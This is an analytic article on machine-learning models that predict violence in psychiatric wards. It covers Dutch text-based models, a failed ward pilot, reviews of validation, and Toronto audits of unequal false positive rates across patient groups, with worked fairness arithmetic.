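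A statistical model works on numbers, so a program first converts the text into them. The simplest method, a bag of words, records which words occur in a note but not their order, so a note that calls a patient "not aggressive" looks much like one that calls him aggressive. Menger and colleagues used a newer method, paragraph2vec, which can take account of word order and negation. It trains on a large collection of notes and gives each text a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording get similar lists. A nurse could not interpret any single number, and the program produces the lists without any information about who became violent.

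The second step is a support vector machine, a method for sorting cases into two classes. It treats each list of numbers as a point in space and looks for the boundary that separates violent admissions from the others by the widest margin. The model classifies a new admission as high risk if its point falls on the violent side. Menger and colleagues concede that the method gives clinicians no straightforward reason for an individual result.

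To get some idea of which terms matter, the researchers separately tested the 1,000 most frequent ones. In Utrecht, "aggressive", "reacts", "offered" and "angry" had the strongest links with later violence, and "emergency medication" and "colleague" were among the top 20. The Rotterdam list included "verbal", "threatening", "staff" and "seclusion room". Each link was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

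Several of these words describe the staff's actions. "Offered" probably refers to medication, and "seclusion room" suggests that someone had already considered or used it. In later work on the Utrecht notes, *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) added facts such as diagnoses and medication to the text. Only the patient's age and the number of words in the notes made a clear difference. Violent patients were younger on average, and staff had written more about them. Nurses presumably write more about patients who worry them, so such a model partly detects the nurses' own concern.

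### Accuracy in a second hospital

Menger and colleagues first tested the method within each hospital. They split the hospital's admissions into five parts, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They kept all of a patient's admissions in the same part, so no model was tested on a patient from its own training data. The AUC was 0.797 in Utrecht and 0.764 in Rotterdam. For comparison, they cite a median AUC of 0.72 for the four most commonly used manual instruments, measured on other patients.

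The two hospitals then exchanged their trained models, and the accuracy dropped in both.

| | Utrecht, own model | Utrecht, Rotterdam's model | Rotterdam, own model | Rotterdam, Utrecht's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.764 | 0.643 |
| Sensitivity | 33.4% | 24.8% | 33.6% | 13.4% |
| Specificity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| Admissions flagged | 285 | 289 | 242 | 246 |
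| Flags that were right | 97 (34%) | 72 (25%) | 83 (34%) | 33 (13%) |
| Violent admissions missed | 193 | 218 | 164 | 214 |

After the exchange, the specificity was still about 93%, so a model wrongly flagged seven or eight of every 100 non-violent patients. This is weak evidence of the model's quality, because picking the same number of admissions at random at the Rotterdam hospital would have given a specificity of 92%. When violence is rare, any method that flags few people leaves most non-violent people unflagged.

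The Utrecht model had low sensitivity in Rotterdam. Of every 100 admissions, it flagged about eight, one of which involved violence, and missed seven others that did. Flagged patients had a 13% chance of a violent incident over four weeks, compared with 7% for unflagged patients.

Under the nine-to-one ratio from the worked example, each hospital's own model reduces total harm by about a quarter compared with flagging nobody, if a flag always prevents the violence. The Utrecht model, when used in Rotterdam, reduces it by only 4%. If the staff's response stops only half of the attacks, using that model leads to slightly more harm than having no model.

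In all four columns, the number of false positives is almost the same as the number of missed cases, because Menger and colleagues chose to balance the two. The balance held after the exchange, so the team apparently adjusted the threshold to the violence rate of the new hospital. A hospital that installs a finished model with a fixed threshold might get even worse results.

*Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a meta-analysis by Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022), swaps the sensitivity and specificity of the exchanged models, listing them as 92.5% and 24.8% at one site and 92.9% and 13.4% at the other. Those figures would mean that the models caught nearly every violent patient but wrongly flagged 75 to 87 of every 100 non-violent ones. The models actually missed most of the violent patients and flagged few people. The mistake may come from the original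 paper, where Menger and colleagues swap the two terms in the discussion section. It did not affect the pooled averages, because Watts and colleagues left this study out of them.

Menger and colleagues did not test why the models performed worse on the other hospital's notes, but the two hospitals differed in both their patients and their wording. The Rotterdam patients were on average 12 years older, more often men and more often admitted with a substance-related disorder. The top 20 terms of the two hospitals share few words beyond "aggressive" and "walks", and where Utrecht nurses wrote "colleague" and "door", those in Rotterdam wrote "staff" and "office". A model trained on one hospital's wording may misjudge another's notes even if the patients behave identically.

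Menger and colleagues conclude that each hospital should train its own model. That is sensible but difficult for small hospitals, which have few violent admissions to train on. In *Federated Learning for Violence Incident Prediction in a Simulated Cross-institutional Psychiatric Setting* (2022), Borger, Mosteiro and colleagues tested an alternative in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. The shared model did better than models trained on one institution alone. However, both "institutions" were groups of wards in the same Utrecht department, so the test did not cover hospitals that write notes differently.

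Reported violence differed even between those wards. Staff reported it in 3% of stays on the ward for patients over 40 with mood and psychotic disorders, and in 16% of stays on the ward for young people with early psychosis. If the whole department used a single threshold, a much larger share of flags would therefore be false on the first ward than on the second. "Local" training may have to use data from a unit smaller than a hospital.

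### The Oxford review

Few developers have checked for such losses. For *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues at the University of Oxford searched the literature up to September 2025 for "black box" models, whose workings a person cannot readily follow. They found 38 studies with 40 models. Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period, and only eight reported calibration, which a ward needs to choose a threshold. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias and do not recommend any current model for use.

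Most of the bias came from the analysis. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable, but the standard for such methods is at least 20. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and seem much more accurate than it is. One Canadian model for inpatient violence reached an AUC of 0.91 with 26 violent outcomes and 67 variables.

In the three studies with an outside test, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.77 in one and from 0.98 to 0.91 in another. In the third, which predicted violent reoffending in the United States, it fell from 0.85 to 0.69 for predictions over six months and from 0.78 to 0.68 for predictions over two years. The Dutch losses of 0.08 and 0.12 are in the same range. Models for suicide show a similar pattern. According to a review cited in *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*,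 only 8% of 167 models had undergone an outside test, and accuracy usually declined in those that had.

The Oxford review is harshly critical of the field, but most of the models it covers predict crime or partner violence. Only eight of its studies concern violence in hospital, and none of those had an outside test. The review includes a 2018 paper by Menger's group but omits the 2019 exchange between Utrecht and Rotterdam, so it slightly understates how much outside testing exists.

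Better language technology alone may not solve the problem. A 2024 American study used BERT, Google's language model, to predict inpatient violence and reached an AUC of 0.78, no higher than that of the 2019 Utrecht model. The two studies used different patients, and BERT is old by now. A newer model might extract more from the same notes, but it would still have to learn from incident reports, and the ward pilot showed how unreliable those can be.

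### The pilot of 2022

The fullest account of such a model in use is a chapter of a doctoral thesis. In *Broken glass in the clinic*, Carboni (2024) followed a three-month pilot in two acute clinics of a Dutch general psychiatric hospital. She spent 50 hours observing staff, attended handovers and evaluation meetings, and interviewed the data scientist who built the model. One clinic had three wards sharing four isolation cells and took all involuntary admissions from the area. The other tested the model on a ward for patients who were somewhat calmer but not ready to go home. Both clinics were short of nurses and relied on temporary workers who often had little experience of aggression.

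The hospital's management chose violence as the topic mostly because the organisation already had access to a model for it. That model, which Carboni does not name, predicted violence over two weeks. The data science department retrained it to cover the next 24 hours, a period in which staff could act. The long-term plan was to replace the Brøset checklist, which the nurses regarded as a burden. The training data were notes and incident reports for patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, according to *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise* (Egher, Carboni and Wehrens, 2025).

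The data scientist used a bag of words and a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts the notes by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain word occurs, and the forest combines the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1. The words that raised the score included "aggressive", "angry", "reacts", "offered", "emergency medications" and "colleague". "Colleague" probably predicts violence because nurses take a colleague along when they approach an aggressive patient.

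As Carboni points out, the model has no information about why a colleague was there, so it would score a patient much the same whether the nurse brought one for company or for protection. Her claim that any mention of a colleague automatically raised the score is too simple, because in a random forest the effect of one word depends on the others in the note. One nurse suspected that the model also counted "aggressive" in sentences that said "not aggressive". Nobody tested this, but a bag-of-words model is prone to that mistake, which was one of Menger's reasons for using a different method.

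The incident reports were a more serious problem. Nurses were supposed to file one through an online portal after each violent incident, but they rarely did. As a result, many training notes containing words such as "throwing" or "hit" were labelled as non-violent. The data scientist called the reports "a bad outcome indicator" and blamed them for the model's poor performance.

The effect of missing reports depends on which ones are missing. If nurses had filed a random third of the incidents, the model would have underestimated every patient's risk by about the same factor but still ranked the patients correctly. But Carboni saw that staff usually overlooked outbursts by patients who angered easily and soon apologised. After a new patient spat in his face, one nurse came back to the office, remarked that it was gross, and went on with his paperwork. A model trained on such reports learns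 to predict which patients nurses will report, so it will underestimate the risk of patients whom nurses readily forgive.

Missing reports also make the model hard to evaluate. If the model flags a patient who then hits someone, and nobody files a report, the flag counts as a false positive.

### Scores that nobody discussed

Every morning the data scientist's spreadsheet listed the patients from highest to lowest risk, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. Egher, Carboni and Wehrens report that the clinic with the three wards sent the list only to the psychiatrist and the coordinator, because it feared a "self-fulfilling prophecy", while the other clinic sent it to the whole staff. No one in either clinic acted on the scores, so the two approaches could not be usefully compared.

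Nurses and psychiatrists were meant to discuss the scores at the morning handover, where they decide who needs a consultation or a change of treatment. Patients' aggression was a major topic at these meetings, but staff never used the scores in their decisions during the pilot. When they did look at the list, they treated it as a curiosity. One nurse found it odd that a patient who spent most of his time in his room had the fourth-highest score. On another day, the patient at the top of the list had asked to be separated from the group, a request the nurse thought had nothing to do with violence.

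Whenever the list and the staff disagreed, the staff assumed that the list was wrong. They may well have been right in most cases, but they did not recheck the patient. Ignoring a score protects patients from false positives but also discards any correct warnings, so the pilot is weak evidence that staff can tell which warnings are correct.

The nurses objected to the model because, they said, aggression depends on the person and the situation. They compared each patient's behaviour with what was usual for that patient, and looked for a reason when it changed. A raised voice might be a threat from one patient but a sign of low blood sugar in a diabetic who needs a snack. Carboni watched a woman in an isolation cell throw a cup of water to the floor, wetting a nurse's foot, after the psychiatrist had offered her medication she didn't want. The staff left and locked the door, but the psychiatrist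 still thought she was much calmer, and they planned to move her back to the ward the next day if the evening went well. A program that used only the written notes would probably have rated her as a higher risk because of the incident.

### Why nurses changed their checklist scores

The nurses were almost as critical of the Brøset checklist, although ratings that included it had shortened seclusions in the Rotterdam trial. Some refused to fill it in, and others described it as a box-ticking exercise in which they copied the previous score. They usually completed it at the end of the shift, after dealing with any trouble, so the score reflected what had happened earlier in the day. They rarely discussed it at handovers, though they did consult it when they were too busy to find out more.

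Unlike the model, the checklist let nurses alter the result. At an evaluation meeting, one nurse described a patient who sometimes kicked a door or threw an ashtray. The nurse saw this as rebellion more than aggression, but the patient scored 6 out of 6, and the protocol called for isolation. The staff gave him medication, then changed the score on the grounds that these had been separate incidents. The nurse also mentioned a patient who was very difficult to handle but scored 0 every day.

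Carboni interprets the changes as a way for nurses to express doubt through the score. That is plausible, and in this case it spared a patient from isolation that the staff thought unnecessary. But she says little about the drawbacks. A temporary worker on the next shift who sees only the lower score does not learn about the ashtray. Staff can also bias a score against a patient, as some in Malmö reportedly did with patients they did not know.

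Staff could not adjust the new model's score, only accept or disregard it. They could influence it only through the notes, and Egher and colleagues report that some nurses tried to work out how their wording affected the result. Had the model stayed in use, nurses might have begun to avoid certain words, which would have made both the notes and the scores less informative.

### Five hundred flags

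At the final evaluation, the data scientist disclosed that the model had flagged more than 500 patient-days on which the nurses' checklist score was below 3. That is between five and six patients a day across the two clinics or, judging from the number of rooms, about one patient-day in seven. Carboni concludes that following the model would have meant taking preventive measures on 500 occasions when nurses would have done nothing.

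The figures do not fully support that conclusion. The usual guidance for the Brøset checklist also recommends preventive measures at a score of 1 or 2, so the nurses may have been taking precautions on some of those days. They had also lowered some of the scores and copied others. The comparison shows only that the model and the nurses disagreed. A flag is a false positive only if the patient did not become violent over the next 24 hours, and the staff filed too few incident reports to establish that. Even when there was no violence, the flag may have been correct, because a nurse could have prevented an attack by calming an irritable patient.

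Still, most of the 500 flags were probably false. In the Toronto study of the DASA checklist, only 3.6% of high scores preceded a patient's first violent incident. At that rate, about 18 of the 500 Dutch flags would have been correct, and even at several times that rate, most would have been false.

The way developers train such models may explain the many flags. Because violence is rare, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that nobody will be violent. Developers often prevent this by giving violent cases more weight. Borger and colleagues multiplied the penalty for errors on violent admissions by the ratio of non-violent to violent admissions, about nine to one in their data, and Mosteiro and colleagues used a similar setting.

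This changes the meaning of the score. Let b be the base rate. The weighting multiplies the odds of violence by (1 − b) / b. A patient whose true risk equals the base rate has odds of b / (1 − b), so the two terms cancel out, the weighted odds are 1, and the score is 0.5. In such a model, therefore:

**a score of 0.5 means an average risk**

If the ward's model had this weighting and violence occurred on 2% of patient-days, a threshold of 0.5 would flag patients whose risk was 2% or more. A psychiatrist who read a score of 0.5 as an even chance of violence would overestimate the risk 25-fold. The developers can correct the scores afterwards, but only if they check calibration, which most studies in the Oxford review did not report.

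The weighting also determines how much a missed attack counts compared with a false alarm. In Borger's data the ratio is nine to one, as in the worked example, but it comes from the rarity of violence rather than a judgment about harm. For a model that predicts violence in the next 24 hours at a base rate of 2%, the same rule would make a missed attack count 49 times as much as a false alarm.

### Missed attacks and needless punishment

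The data scientist worried about false negatives. She had noticed patients who had what she called a "one-off explosion of violence", with no warning in their notes, and she thought the model's main weakness was that it missed them. She did not worry in the same way about flagging patients who would have harmed no one.

Other Dutch developers have taken the same position. Mosteiro and colleagues write that, given the nature of violence, avoiding false negatives matters more than avoiding false positives. They say the opposite might hold if interventions were too expensive for a hospital to provide to most patients, but they do not consider the harm to a patient who receives an injection for no reason. Borger and colleagues also consider it more important to identify violent patients correctly than non-violent ones.

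This attitude is understandable in people who work with data. A missed attack leaves an injured nurse and an incident report, so developers can see the error, but nothing in their records marks a needless sedation as a mistake. This is especially true if the patient then stays calm, because the flag seems to have worked.

The nurses knew that warning a psychiatrist about a patient could set off a series of measures. Staff might raise the dose of a sedative, dissolve medication in the patient's food, or lock the patient in an isolation cell. If the patient refused an injection, several nurses would have to hold the patient down. The nurses also believed that responding to fear or sadness with coercion would make matters worse. After a patient hit a window, a nurse and a doctor wondered aloud whether this was aggression or just anger, and whether anger justified heavily sedating the patient.

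The nurses worried about false positives even though they were the people most likely to be hit. They had to carry out the coercion and keep working with the patient afterwards, and they trusted their own ability to see trouble coming. That trust may be misplaced for the sudden outbursts that the data scientist had in mind. Both sides had a point, but the clinics had no procedure for weighing false positives against false negatives. The data scientist tuned the model without the nurses, and the threshold was already set at 0.5 when it reached the wards.

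### Does an early flag lead to punishment?

In *Doubt or punish*, the journal version of Carboni's thesis chapter, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is more fundamental than a badly chosen threshold. They distinguish two ways of acting on a future danger. Precaution means responding to a sign that has already appeared, for example by giving more sedation to a patient who has been raising their voice. Pre-emption means acting before there is any sign, for example by sedating a quiet patient because an algorithm has flagged them.

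In Carboni and colleagues' account, nurses practise precaution tempered by doubt. They see a sign, ask what it might mean, and often decide to leave it alone. An algorithm is worth having only if it flags patients the nurses had not worried about, so what it adds is pre-emption. Those patients have not done anything that staff could discuss or excuse. The algorithm can deliver its promised benefit only if staff sedate or isolate people earlier and more often. Carboni and colleagues conclude that wards can hardly adopt pre-emption without also adopting a punitive attitude.

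They support this with the political geographer Louise Amoore's view that a responsible decision has to acknowledge that its consequences cannot be known. A single score hides the doubts and alternative explanations behind it. On this view, more data would not help, because the mistake is trying to simplify an ethical decision.

One weakness is the claim that the model works ahead of any warning sign. Its only source was the nurses' notes, and words like "angry" and "emergency medications" describe signs that a nurse had already noticed. The model weighed those signs differently, giving a high score to a note about anger that the nurse had judged harmless. A ward could in principle discuss this disagreement about evidence. The disagreement may also make the flag more objectionable in one respect, because the score overrides an excuse that the nurse had already accepted.

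Early action also need not be punishment. A nurse doesn't need a warning sign to offer someone a walk or ask how they slept. In the Melbourne trial, staff responded to risk scores in this mild way, and aggression fell. Carboni and colleagues say little about such responses, although they accept that other uses of machine learning might suit psychiatry.

Their argument is stronger as a prediction about wards like these two, where an early flag could well lead to earlier coercion. The pilot had no agreed response to a flag, and staff on the Finnish ward that introduced the DASA without one mostly responded to high scores with medication and seclusion. The clinics were short of experienced staff, and a temporary worker who has never met the diabetic patient has no grounds for doubting the score. Such a ward may also lack the time for a long conversation, whereas giving a sedative takes a few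 minutes.

The pilot cannot show whether the model would have had a punitive effect, because nobody measured coercion or violence before, during or after it. The staff ignored the scores, so Carboni observed no case in which a flag led to sedation or isolation. She documents the nurses' refusal to go along with the model and infers what would have happened if they had. She acknowledges some of the study's limits, saying that she did not investigate whether the model's flags were wrong and that different tuning, with nurses involved, might have produced less strange results. She also reports that nurses and psychiatrists were uneasy about isolation and liked the idea of using early warnings to phase it out, though this would probably mean more sedation.

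A better test would begin with a silent period, when the software computes scores that nobody on the ward sees. Someone outside the team would read the notes for incidents that nurses had not reported, as the Swiss researchers did, and count how many flagged patients became violent within 24 hours. The hospital could then show the scores to staff on randomly chosen wards, with an agreed response to each flag, and record every time a flagged patient was sedated or secluded. If Carboni and colleagues are right, flagged patients on those wards would face more coercion than patients with the same scores on wards where the scores stayed hidden.

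## The Toronto audit of who is wrongly flagged

A ward's overall false positive rate does not show which patients are wrongly flagged. If most of them belong to one group, a ward that acts on flags will coerce that group more often for the same conduct. *Predictive care* (2023), a research protocol on predicting violence in emergency psychiatry, noted that no study had examined which patients were over-represented among false positives. Two studies at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto, have since examined this, one for a machine-learning model and the other for the nurses' own ratings.

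### A model that failed equalized odds

The 2026 preprint *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* covers 17,703 patients who received acute care between January 2016 and May 2022, with 42,719 days of observation, or fewer than three per patient on average. The researchers trained algorithms to predict aggressive incidents from coded fields in the record, without the free text that the Dutch models used. A random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.812, about the same as the Utrecht model's on Utrecht patients.

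The researchers then tested the predictions for equalized odds. A score meets this criterion if neither its sensitivity nor its false positive rate differs between groups. For example, it would flag the same share of Black and White patients among those who become violent, and the same share among those who do not.

The model's false positive rate was higher for Middle Eastern and Black patients, for men, for people whom police had brought to emergency care, and for people in unstable or supportive housing. Among groups defined by both race and gender, Middle Eastern men had the highest rate. The gaps were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but with this many observations even a modest gap can be significant.

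### The nurses' own ratings

Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) had already studied risk ratings by CAMH's nurses, using 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients between 2016 and 2022. All the patients came in through the emergency department, where nurses rated them on the DASA, the seven-item checklist. The researchers looked at who received a high rating, who became violent, and who was rated high but did not become violent.

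According to Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), the ratings matched the outcome in 76% of cases, most of them patients with low ratings who stayed calm. Rating every patient as low risk would be correct more often, 83% of the time, if violence were as common as in Moscovici and colleagues' DASA study. The ratings matched the outcome much less often for Black patients, patients brought in by police and patients in supportive or unstable housing.

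Patients with a high rating who did not become violent were more likely to be male than female, and more likely to be Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern than White. When Dharma and colleagues adjusted for all the factors at once, the associations with race and gender shrank or were no longer significant, but other associations remained. Patients who arrived with police were 2.14 times as likely as those who admitted themselves to receive a high rating without later violence (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to be flagged this way as those with depression or anxiety. Patients in supportive or unstable housing were also more likely to be flagged this way than those who owned a home.

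Race could still have made a difference, because the adjusted analysis compares Black and White patients who arrived in the same way, lived in the same kind of housing and had the same type of diagnosis. If police bring in a larger share of Black patients, the adjusted effect of race leaves that out, even though it is one of the ways race affects a rating. Dharma and colleagues similarly see police admission, housing and severe illness as the main drivers of the inequities that patients from racial minorities face.

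### How bias can enter

Bias can first enter when a patient arrives. The Toronto preprint mentions unequal access to psychiatric care and racial profiling when police take people to hospital. If officers take in Black people for milder disturbances than they take in White people, arriving with police is weaker evidence of danger for a Black patient. A model that gives police arrival the same weight for everyone will then overestimate that patient's risk.

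The direct evidence on policing concerns arrests. Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021), in *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*, cite a meta-analysis which found that police were more likely to arrest members of minority groups, even after controlling for the seriousness of the alleged offence, the evidence, the presence of witnesses and the suspect's record. Officers also use discretion when they take someone to hospital, so a similar pattern is plausible there. Housing may have a similar effect, because staff in a supportive residence can report a disturbance that nobody would notice in a private house.

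Bias can also enter when staff decide what to record. The Dutch nurses rarely logged outbursts by patients they readily forgave, and if nurses forgive one group more readily than another, the second group will look more violent in the records. *Appraising risk factors of aggression in children and adolescents* (2023) found higher odds of aggressive incidents among young inpatients of African descent and recommended using such findings to improve prevention. An incident count alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the patients' behaviour and how much from the reporting.

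Finally, the staff's response to a patient can change the outcome. The Mental Elf's *Inequity in action* describes inpatients from minority ethnic groups as more likely to undergo rapid tranquillisation. Sedation can prevent the violence that a flag predicted, so it would inflate the measured false positive rate most in the group that staff sedate most. A response can also provoke violence. Hogan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that flags a man named John, whom the police then find agitated at home, perhaps because of their arrival. Similarly, if a flagged patient lashes out at the nurses who surround him, the flag counts as correct.

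Separating these effects requires a comparison with what patients do when nobody intervenes, which hospitals seldom allow. One exception is the Baxstrom cohort, American patients whom professionals had judged too dangerous to leave secure institutions. Hogan and colleagues recount that few committed further violence after a Supreme Court decision led to their transfer. Statisticians can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) does to audit clinical models. The estimate is reliable only if the reasons for treatment were recorded, and staff often don't record a nurse's unease about a patient.

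### Equal flags with unequal errors

Even without any of these biases, a score can fail equalized odds. Suppose a score has a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 10% in two groups, so a flag indicates the same risk in both. Patients become violent on 2% of days in group A and 4% of days in group B.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent days | 20 | 40 |
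| Violent days flagged | 14 | 28 |
| All flags | 140 | 280 |
| False flags | 126 | 252 |
| Days without violence | 980 | 960 |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 26.3% |

A calm patient in group B is twice as likely to receive a false flag. Group B has twice as many violent days to catch, and the score raises nine false flags for every correct one in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, where p is the group's base rate and PPV the positive predictive value:

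**false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity**

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate, p. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct, and some gap in the error rates was unavoidable because the recorded reoffending rate in the Florida data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

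Equalized odds has the reverse problem. If the score in the example had a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 12.9% in both groups, a flag would be right 10% of the time in group A and 18.5% in group B. Staff who treated all flags alike would intervene against patients in group A on weaker evidence.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) identifies when even the best possible model would have equal error rates across groups. Among the situations studied, equal error rates were guaranteed only when the groups differed in how often the outcome occurred, the signs preceding it were the same in both groups, and the model ignored group membership. In psychiatry, irritability or a raised voice would have to be as common in one group as in another among patients who become violent, and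 also among those who do not. Carboni's nurses would doubt this, because they judged each patient's behaviour against what was usual for that patient.

Some scholars conclude that error rates are the wrong thing to compare. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that this measure can improve when predictions get worse. In its data on defendants, making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate lowered their false positive rate, which matched the White rate when their scores had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance.

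The Toronto gaps could therefore occur even if the model estimates everyone's risk correctly. The positive predictive value and calibration in each group would help show whether it does. If flags on Black patients are right as often as flags on White patients, different base rates could explain much of the gap. If they are right less often, the model probably exaggerates Black patients' risk. The same reasoning applies to the nurses' ratings, because patients brought in by police may really be violent more often.

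### When the base rates themselves are biased

Hogan and colleagues accept that a disparity isn't necessarily unfair. If one group commits more violence and the score is equally accurate for both groups, higher scores for that group may be justified. But that justification depends on measuring violence objectively, and they reject the assumption that official records do so.

Now suppose that both groups are actually violent on 4% of days, but nurses report every incident in group B and only a random half of those in group A. The score's flags are the same as before.

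| Per 1,000 patient-days | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent days | 40 | 40 |
| Violent days in the records | 20 | 40 |
| All flags | 140 | 280 |
| Flags that are right, by the records | 14 (10%) | 28 (10%) |
| Flags that are really right | 28 (20%) | 28 (10%) |
| Real false positive rate | 11.7% | 26.3% |

The two groups are equally violent, but staff receive twice as many flags on group B, and those flags are right half as often as flags on group A. The records, however, are identical to those in the first example. An auditor would find a positive predictive value of 10% in both groups and could reasonably attribute the gap in false positive rates to group B's higher recorded base rate.

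*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) tested how far an audit's conclusions depend on assumptions about unrecorded offences. In two criminal justice data sets, even small biases in the recorded outcomes could call the conclusions into question. The method suits psychiatry well because a hospital could state how much under-reporting in one group would overturn its audit, then judge whether that much is likely.

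More data of the same kind would not help, because incidents would still be missing from it. Pfohl and colleagues add that an audit can mislead if the way patients enter the data is biased, which is a concern when police decide who comes to hospital.

### Which error matters on a ward

A hospital's choice of fairness criterion should depend on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have been violent. For a screening test that triggers a second look, it suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter more. For a score that a doctor reads against one threshold, it puts calibration first. A ward can use the same risk score for all three purposes.

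Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that fairness is a particular concern in "polar" decisions, where people generally prefer one result to the other. If a flag leads to sedation or a locked room, patients want to avoid it, and the group with more false positives is worse off. But if the flag leads to an hour with an experienced nurse, the group with more missed cases is worse off.

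The second kind of loss appears in PRIME, the model from another Ontario hospital. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that it identified 38% of adverse events among White patients but only 16% among Black patients and 16% among First Nations patients. Some of the missed events were self-harm or suicide attempts by patients who needed help. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to small numbers. The evaluation year included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients, which also makes these percentages imprecise.

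First Nations and Black patients may need different remedies. For First Nations patients the model had an AUC of 0.80, so it ranked them nearly as well as it ranked White patients but placed too few of them above the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of their events with a moderate increase in false positives. For Black patients the AUC was 0.69, and lowering the threshold would mostly replace missed cases with false positives.

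The two Ontario models erred in opposite directions for Black patients: the Toronto model raised too many false flags on them, while PRIME missed too many of their events. These results don't contradict each other, because the models predict different outcomes and serve different patients. But a hospital that bought a model and corrected it for the bias found in another could easily make the model's actual bias worse.

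### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group. Chouldechova considers this the preferred approach in some cases, because it can equalise the error rates if the hospital accepts that a flag will mean different things in different groups. However, staff would miss more violence. In the first example, suppose the hospital raised the threshold for group B until its false positive rate fell to group A's 12.9%. If the positive predictive value stayed at 10%, the sensitivity in group B would drop from 70% to 34%, and staff would miss 26 of its 40 violent days instead of 12. In practice they would miss fewer than 26, because the remaining flags would be more accurate. The missed violence would harm nurses and other patients, including patients from group B.

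Separate thresholds also mean that two patients with the same predicted risk can be treated differently because of their race, which many patients and staff would find hard to accept. To set the thresholds, a hospital needs data on each group, and for groups such as Middle Eastern men it may have only a handful of violent cases.

Reweighting instead changes how much each violent case counts in the training data. Cases count for less if they come from a group with a high recorded rate of violence, and for more if they come from a group with a low one, until the weighted rates are equal. If the two groups in the example were the same size, counting each violent day 1.5 times in group A and 0.75 times in group B would give both a rate of about 3%.

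Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, tried this on 3,192 admissions in Utrecht. Their model predicted which patients would receive benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, after their first two weeks in hospital. Women received the favourable prediction 79% as often as men, according to *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence*. Reweighting reduced the bias without making the model less accurate.

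That success may not carry over to violence. Mosteiro and colleagues had a clinical reason to think that gender should play no part in prescribing benzodiazepines, so they could treat the difference as an error. No such assumption is safe for violence, because men may really be more dangerous on some wards. If the recorded rates are right, reweighting makes the model overestimate the risk in one group and underestimate it in the other. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* also cites a systematic assessment in which fairness criteria made models less accurate and brought debatable gains in fairness.

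Deleting race from the inputs is easier but probably does little, because housing, police arrival and diagnosis carry much of the same information. Language models may infer race even when nobody states it. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (Lutton, 2025) describes a test in which such models were more likely to suggest inferior psychiatric treatment when a hypothetical patient was stated or implied to be Black. Deleting race can also do harm. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, models that lacked group membership misjudged the risk of some groups whenever the same signs meant different things in different groups, and adding group membership corrected this.

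Better labels would address the problem closer to its source. The hospital could check a sample of notes for unreported incidents and compare the reporting rates between groups. It could also train the model only on physical assaults, which leave less room for interpretation than "verbal aggression". But reading notes takes time, and the notes may share the reports' bias if the same nurses wrote both. Assaults are also much rarer than threats, so the model would have fewer cases to learn from.

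### Doing without the model

Leaving the prediction to hospital staff could avoid these difficulties but would not remove the bias. Chouldechova warns against abandoning data-driven tools because of bad headlines, since these tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement and human decisions may be racially biased too. Hogan and colleagues agree that validated tools consistently do better than unstructured clinical judgement, but have serious doubts about using machine learning for this purpose.

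The ratings by CAMH's nurses partly support this. The nurses used a structured checklist, which should leave less room for prejudice than an unaided impression, but they still gave false high ratings most often to many of the same groups as the model did. Dharma and colleagues measured risk ratios and the later study measured false positive rates, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the nurses or the model treated Black patients more unfairly. The model's errors are easier to investigate, because researchers can change one input and run the model again on six years of records, whereas a nurse who knows that the police brought a patient in can't rate him again without that knowledge.

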